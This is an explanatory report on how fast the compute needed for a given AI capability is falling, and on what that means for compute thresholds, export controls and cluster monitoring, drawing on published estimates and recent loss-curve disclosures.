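# Where Gains in AI Training Efficiency Come From, and What They Mean for Governing AI Through Compute

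## What is algorithmic efficiency, and why does governing AI through compute depend on it?

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power, or "compute", a training method needs to bring an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a given level of performance. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and rate hardware by the operations it performs per second. They keep finding methods that need fewer operations for the same result. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Several governments have written quantities of compute into their rules for AI, and every such rule depends on an assumption about what a given amount of compute can produce.

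### How developers train a model and count the compute

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this process in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor on a very large corpus of data. Compression and prediction amount to the same task because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

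Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

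The second stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further, largely by reinforcement learning, a procedure that has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI developer Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems, and that it does not affect pretraining loss. Two models with the same loss can therefore have quite different abilities, and a study that measures efficiency by loss can reach a different figure from one that uses scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

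For pretraining, a simple formula gives the compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied it to 809 models:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens thus takes about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The formula leaves out post-training. That mattered little in 2024, when Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that post-training typically took much less compute than pretraining,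 but it understates the total for any developer that uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

One can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. Sastry and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia sold at the time, performs at most 990 trillion operations per second. At 30 per cent of that speed, a run of GPT-4's size needs about 19 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 10,000 chips, and would have cost about $100 million at the rental prices of the day.

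### What an efficiency gain is

Suppose the best known method reaches a loss of 2.0 after 10^24 operations, and a year later somebody finds a method that reaches the same loss after 5 × 10^23. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 2, because the old method needs twice as many operations to match it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define this gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C.

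Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. A developer that spends 10^24 operations using a method twice as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 2 × 10^24. If it then buys four times as many chips and finds a further threefold efficiency gain, its actual compute is 4 × 10^24 and its effective compute is 2.4 × 10^25. The measure is convenient because it puts better methods and bigger clusters on one scale.

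Effective compute is also a simplification. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of C because the same change in method can help little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In his example, the gain is a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Separate gains also don't always multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one at a time, the total gain was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual results. Multiplying published gains is therefore likely to overestimate effective compute.

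The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because the gains come from better training data as well as from changes to the network's design and to the rule for updating parameters. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that, in small training runs of up to 10^19 operations, improvements in public datasets since 2019 had saved more compute than improvements in published model recipes.

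Algorithmic efficiency is separate from the price of hardware. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish hardware price performance, which is how many operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance those operations produce. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least two hundredfold. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of about fifty comes from better methods and from savings such as chips built for faster, less precise arithmetic, which Pilz and colleagues credit with up to a further tenfold gain.

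Cheaper chips let more developers afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so a rule set at that level covers more of them. Better training methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute, so a developer can stay below the threshold and still reach a capability that once required crossing it.

Running a finished model is called inference, and the compute it takes is separate from training compute. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but a cluster of only a few to run. Reducing the compute needed to run a model doesn't change the number of operations used to train it. However, a developer can substitute inference compute for training compute by letting a model work longer on each question, which gives better answers without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the inference stage, treats this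 substitution as a loophole distinct from training efficiency, although both weaken rules that consider only training compute.

### Why governments chose compute

Skilled people build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern. They argue that compute matters because developers who train with more of it have reliably obtained more capable models, and that four of its properties make governing it feasible.

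Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and storage, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse its use to others, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Algorithms have neither property. Once a paper is online, anyone can copy it, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. Compute is quantifiable too, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for research talent. Finally, very few companies can supply it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. In August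 2026, Barnett still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

Sastry and colleagues also argue for acting at the training stage because it is the last point at which the activity is large enough to find. Once a model exists, copies of it can run on modest hardware where regulators can't see them, and thieves may steal a model even if its developer keeps it private.

Three kinds of rule depend on this reasoning. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to particular countries, as the United States has done with China since October 2022. Cluster monitoring requires the owners of large groups of connected chips to report them, or to let others check what the chips are doing. Monitoring can also help enforce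 a compute cap, which limits the compute an actor may own or use.

The case for governing AI through compute has weak points apart from efficiency. A satellite image of a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. Some specialised models are powerful despite using little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the argument that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but points out that regulators in practice rely on figures that developers report. The European Union, the United States and Britain had not set up any independent technical means of checking them.

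Efficiency gains can also undermine compute limits even when every reported figure is accurate and every chip is accounted for. Barnett considers a regime that bans training above a threshold and gathers all large clusters into monitored data centres. As methods improve, developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold allows, so governments have to lower the threshold. Later, developers can train the same model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett's regime would therefore also restrict research into better methods. Without that restriction, researchers could build up an algorithmic overhang, a stock of methods discovered but not yet used, which could produce a sudden jump in capability once somebody lifted or broke the limit.

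Sastry and colleagues accept that efficiency gains make AI somewhat less governable through compute each year, but they doubt that this defeats the approach. They think how much it matters depends on whether the danger comes from a fixed level of capability or from being ahead of everyone else. The compute needed to match a 2023 model falls over time, which is called catch-up progress, while the compute needed to build the best model of the day rises.

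### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues formalized this argument by adapting earlier work on the efficient use of data. They describe two effects of any gain in efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given capability, because it now takes less compute. The performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher capability with the compute it already has. On a graph of performance against compute, a better method shifts the whole curve. The access effect corresponds to the horizontal gap between the old and new curves, and the performance effect to the vertical gap.

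The numbers in this example are invented, and Pilz and colleagues work in dollars, but the logic is the same. Suppose a frontier developer, a company training models at or near the highest capability of the day, uses 10^26 operations for a training run. A compute-poor developer, one with roughly a tenth or less of the leading companies' compute, uses 10^24, and a university group uses 10^22. Some worrying capability takes 10^27 operations with today's methods, and methods improve tenfold a year for everyone. The frontier developer reaches the capability after one year, the compute-poor developer after three and the university group after five. By then the frontier developer's effective compute is 10^31, still ten thousand times the university group's.

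The capability therefore spreads while the leader stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first among the largest spenders on compute, where a government that oversees large clusters can find them, and that this oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". In the invented case, the government has two years to prepare defences before a second developer has the capability, and four before a university group does. Whether defences help depends on the capability. Pilz and colleagues point to biotechnology as a field where attackers may have the advantage even over a defender with better models.

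This simple picture depends on assumptions that they later relax. Spending changes over time, and the largest investors have increased theirs much faster than others, which widens the gap. A ceiling on useful performance narrows it. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left leaders in that task almost nothing to gain while others caught up. Some actors also obtain capabilities without paying for the original training. They can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

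The most important assumption here is that everybody receives each gain at once. Pilz and colleagues doubted this in 2023. OpenAI had published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods were accumulating inside frontier developers and reaching others only through leaks, staff who changed employer and parallel discovery. In their statistics, Mertens and colleagues likewise separate gains that all developers share from gains particular to one company.

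If the frontier developer in the invented case is the only one to find the tenfold gain and keeps it secret, its effective compute rises to 10^27 and it reaches the capability in the first year, as before, but nobody else comes any closer. Only the performance effect operates, and a threshold at 10^25 still covers the company that has the capability. If a university group finds the gain and publishes it, or if the secret leaks within months, the access effect operates as well. Each such gain then brings the compute-poor developer, whose runs of 10^24 operations fall below the threshold, closer to the capability. A published gain that helps only in very large runs falls in between, because few of the developers who can read about it can use it.

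## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The invented example above assumed that methods improve tenfold a year. Published estimates for language models range from about 3 times to about 60 times a year, and an older estimate for image recognition is below 2. Noise in the data explains part of this spread. Much of the rest is because researchers hold different things constant. Some fix a pretraining loss and others a benchmark score. Some track the leading models, while others look for the model that matches an old result with the least compute.

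### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how little compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The target was 79.1 per cent "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of images. They retrained later networks from public code and counted the operations each had used when it reached the target. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year.

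This estimate is the easiest to interpret, because the performance target is fixed and Hernandez and Brown counted the operations themselves, but it still depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how far each training step moves the parameters, which often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four. On a translation test, they found a 61-fold gain in only three years, so the rate for image recognition may not carry over to other tasks.

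The count also begins only when some system first reaches the target, so it leaves out whatever made the target reachable. Hernandez and Brown give the example of Go, where scaling up DQN, an early method for learning to play video games, to the level of DeepMind's program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used. They therefore think the 44-fold figure may strongly underestimate progress in image classification.

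### Language models with the pretraining loss held constant

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Each had a measured loss on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. The models differ in size, training data and loss, so the researchers could not simply line up pairs that performed equally well. They fitted a formula instead:

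L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

L is the loss. N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that represents better methods and is assumed to grow by a constant percentage each year. The other constants are estimated from the data. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model with the same number of parameters and tokens, the difference is attributed to better methods. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the growth rates of the two factors gives the growth rate of effective compute from better methods.

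Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which writers usually round to 3. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues later tried to trace to particular innovations. Nobody has observed a gain that large directly, and no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues also warn that some methods may help only at certain scales. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so they attribute more of the progress to added compute than to better methods.

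The estimate covers pretraining only and cannot separate better algorithms from better data. It may also be biased because developers choose how much compute to use, as the economist Parker Whitfill has pointed out. If companies that discover good methods respond by paying for larger training runs, the large runs in the dataset will tend to be the ones with good methods. A statistical fit will then overstate the effect of compute and underestimate the rate of efficiency gain. If companies with poor methods instead use more compute to make up for them, the estimated rate will be too high. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that compute and methods had improved together, which made the effects of each hard to separate.

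An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher sets the compute. Patel and Han ran one with small models and found that, between 2019 and 2025, better public datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year. However, their largest runs were about a millionth the size of a frontier run, and they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their figure is best read as a rate for small models trained with published methods.

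### Leading models with a benchmark score held constant

Loss leaves out everything that post-training adds, so later work turned to benchmarks. These have a problem of their own: a benchmark that is hard enough to separate today's models gives older ones a score of zero, and a benchmark suited to older models gives today's a score near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. The best models rose by 0.55 units a year on that scale, which is about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. They then split the rise into two parts:

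capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. To avoid the bias that Whitfill described, the estimate of k uses only comparisons within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. A developer that kept last year's method would therefore need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to make up for a year of improvement in methods.

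Small errors in k matter a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1x to 50x a year, and only twelve models determine k. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure raised it to 0.22 and lowered the rate to between 2.7x and 3.5x a year. Under Whitfill's argument, the rate should fall in this way if better methods and bigger runs go together, which suggests that the earlier estimate of 3x was somewhat low.

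Other errors could inflate the figure. Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the five authors work, cautions that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving its general ability. If recent developers do this more than earlier ones did, part of the measured rise in b is not a real gain in ability.

### Catch-up progress

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. This method needs no formula relating capability to compute. On the median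 line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted towards the scores with better data gives a factor of about 60. For the following year, Scher expected a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher. That is an elevenfold reduction, equivalent to nearly fiftyfold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. It produced about seven times as much text to complete the same benchmarks, so higher inference compute offset some of the reduction in training compute.

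Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same procedure in an appendix to their 2025 paper and got yearly gains ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold. They considered it unreliable. In their example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. The comparison mainly shows that Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its quality. Scher replied that the appendix draws on more models than the main estimate, which relies on twelve models for k.

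Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the 2025 paper, raised a similar objection to Scher's result. He argued that the result depended mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so almost any competent successor would look like a breakthrough by comparison. Shah proposed separate figures for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. He also thought the method could not be trusted because its results for individual scores ranged from 1.15 to more than 19,000 a year.

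When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He also pointed to three lower scores that neither model influenced, where the rate was between 16 and 26. Shah conceded that his claim about the two models was wrong, though he thought the drop in the average was large for removing what was in effect one model. He still believed that the method overstates progress, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift compute from training to inference. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress. Both also forecast the least training compute that would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 operations, a year after its release in September 2025. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 operations, a saving of about thirteenfold, and Scher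 predicted 1.9 × 10^23, so their forecasts differed by less than a factor of two.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. This is a price in money, which also falls when chips get cheaper, and it can't be converted directly into training compute.

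### Which rate matters for which rule

Researchers can observe catch-up progress by comparing the first model to reach a capability with later ones that needed less compute. Progress at the frontier is the gain in leading developers' capabilities that comes from better methods. Measuring it involves a model that nobody trained, one built with the old method and scaled up until it matches the new one. Researchers have to estimate how that model would have performed, and Ho and colleagues provide formulas for doing so.

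The two rates can differ because a follower knows that the capability is possible, may have read how the leader did it, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. A follower can also overtake a leader that wasted compute. These advantages make catch-up faster but don't help the leader build something new.

| Estimate | Held constant | What it tracks | Yearly factor | Time for a tenfold fall |
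|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet accuracy | Catch-up, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss | Trend across all models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | Leading models, up to 2025 | 6 | 15 months |
| MIRI | Intelligence Index score | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months |

The last column matters most for compute thresholds. If a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10^26 operations, catch-up progress determines how long it takes until a run of 10^25 is enough. That takes about two years if the compute needed falls 3-fold each year, and seven months if it falls 60-fold, which is less time than most legislatures need to amend a law. The same rate determines when the training run fits on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice.

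The rate at the frontier matters more for a compute cap because it determines how far leading developers can still advance on a fixed amount of compute. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the actual 0.55. A freeze on training compute would then slow progress by a little under half, although the 0.3 figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

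Export controls involve both catch-up and frontier progress. If the aim is to deny a country a particular capability, catch-up progress limits how long the controls can work. If the aim is to keep that country's developers behind, success depends on whether they receive the same frontier gains as everyone else. When both sides' efficiency improves at the same rate, chip supply still determines the ratio of their effective compute.

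### The loss curves of 2026

All of these estimates depend on what outsiders know about the leading companies' models. They learned somewhat more on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. He measured the base models, before post-training, on a fixed sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase that none of them had trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which he said began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, had a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as in the previous section, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as evidence from inside a closed company that pretraining was still yielding gains.

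Pretraining loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. At METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

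One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. In this account, a new base model in March 2026 combined the research of those two years, and the company could then add the compute it had accumulated. If so, the steep line reflects this catch-up and is a poor basis for projections into 2027. The writer considers this the leading explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

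Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI describes the held-out sample as small. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the curve before 2026 look too flat.

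Another possible explanation is the choice of code as the test. Recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on it may fall faster than their loss on text in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested whether this matters, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result barely changed with the choice of text. The use of code is therefore less likely to be decisive, though these results cannot rule out a peculiarity of OpenAI's private sample.

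The more serious difficulty is that OpenAI's loss breaks its earlier trend while two broad capability indices do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers published a note on 5 December about this difference. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a benchmark score also depends on what the model can achieve over a long chain of reasoning. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

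Other evidence shows that capability can rise while loss stays the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same loss, capability still rose with release date, at 52 per cent of the rate for the best open-weight models (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). A company's loss curve could therefore stay flat for a year while its models improved a good deal.

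### What the curves reveal about efficiency

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, not compute, so the same curve is consistent with very different gains in efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.05 when the method stays the same. On METR's steeper line, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, as much as a 250-fold increase in compute would achieve. If the compute used in OpenAI's training runs did not grow over that period, better methods account for the whole factor of 250. If it grew tenfold, efficiency improved 25-fold, and if it grew a hundredfold, efficiency improved only 2.5-fold.

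Kaplan responded to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. The loss levels on the two charts can't be compared, because companies use different tokenizers and test data. Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. In 2024, by contrast, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the gains up to 2023 to scaling. Both can be true if the balance has since shifted, or if much of the recent progress came from post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

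Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. Outside estimates of efficiency rely on such figures. Overestimating the compute of the first model to reach a capability makes later catch-up look faster than it was, while overestimating a follower's compute makes it look slower. Scher kept only the compute figures that Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely", which reduces the problem but also removes many of the leading companies' models. Outsiders could separate efficiency from scale in the new curves only if OpenAI and Anthropic published each model's training compute alongside its loss.

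## Do efficiency gains help most the developers with the most compute?

Most estimates in the previous section give one efficiency factor per year, as if a better method saved a university group and a frontier developer the same proportion of their compute. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption by training small models with older and newer methods and checking how the saving changed as the models grew. Most of the improvements saved the same modest proportion at every size. Two larger changes were scale-dependent, meaning they saved a larger proportion of compute in larger runs. In the group's reconstruction, these two account for most of the efficiency gained up to 2023.

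### Small experiments find small gains

An ablation experiment removes or replaces one component of a working system to measure how much it contributes. Gundlach and colleagues started from a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and counted the operations each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, a perplexity of about 200.

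The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep training stable. AdamW, the usual rule for updating parameters, cut the number of operations by a factor of 1.67 compared with the simpler rule it replaced. A newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17. Schedules for the size of the training steps differed by less than 5 per cent.

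The gains from these separate changes did not multiply. The group also built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted at once. The separate results implied that the modern version would need 3.55 times fewer operations, but on the fitted curves it needed only 1.33 times fewer. The same shortfall explains why the total gain since the design that preceded the transformer was 7.9 times rather than 21.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the surrounding parts were designed for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes.

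The factors for mixture of experts, datasets and tokenizers, about 2, 3 and 1.6, come from other papers. Multiplied by the measured factor of 7.9, they give a total efficiency gain of about 76. The trend that Ho and colleagues fitted implies a gain of 22,000 over the same period, about 290 times as much.

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran similar tests on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Their co-author Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that three methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. One of them, FlashAttention, makes a calculation faster without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in compute was probably smaller than that. Josephson reports gains of 10 to 50 times or more for methods that need a lot of compute, chiefly the transformer, and attributes perhaps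 99 per cent of the historical total to these methods. However, the group trained models of only one size, so it relied on earlier literature to classify the methods.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, most strong language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads text one token at a time. After each token, it updates its memory, a fixed-size list of numbers, and uses it to predict the next token. Information from the start of a paragraph can affect predictions at the end only if it stays in memory through every update in between.

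Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It keeps a separate record of every token in the passage and combines these records using a mechanism called attention. At each position, the network computes a score for every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the records. In the sentence "The keys that she left on the kitchen table were rusty", a transformer can give "keys" a large weight when it predicts "were", however many words separate them.

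To compare the two designs, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million on web text. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each design and fitted a curve to the best results:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

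Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, by about 2.4-fold on the fitted curves for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as many to reach 4.4. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the later improvements in the test reduced the compute transformers needed by roughly the same factor at every scale.

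Large and small developers both gain from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, but the exponents imply that it also increases the advantage of having more compute. A developer with ten times its rival's compute has about 14 per cent less removable loss if both use LSTMs, and about 19 per cent less if both use transformers.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Since C = 6 × N × D, a developer can use a given amount of compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, recommended putting most of any extra compute into parameters. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found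 that the two should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. Later work traced the error to the 2020 study's small models, its omission of some parameters from the count, and its fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla rule was right and calculated how much compute the older rule wasted. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10^20 operations, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 times at 10^24. A university group training at 10^20 operations therefore had little to gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. These figures apply to a developer that had followed the older rule exactly, and nobody knows how many did.

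### Adding up the gains

The group then extended its curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the figure it uses for a typical notable model of 2023. Because gains multiply, the table gives them in doublings, which is the same as measuring shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Change to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
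| Gains assumed equal at every scale, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues find, which works out at 2.1 times a year. The 22,000-fold figure is 6.5 times larger, and they attribute the gap to data, tokenizers, smaller innovations or error in their own curves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for a rate of 1.5 times a year at small scale. Over ten years, a rate of 2.1 compounds to about 1,700-fold and a rate of 1.5 to about 58-fold.

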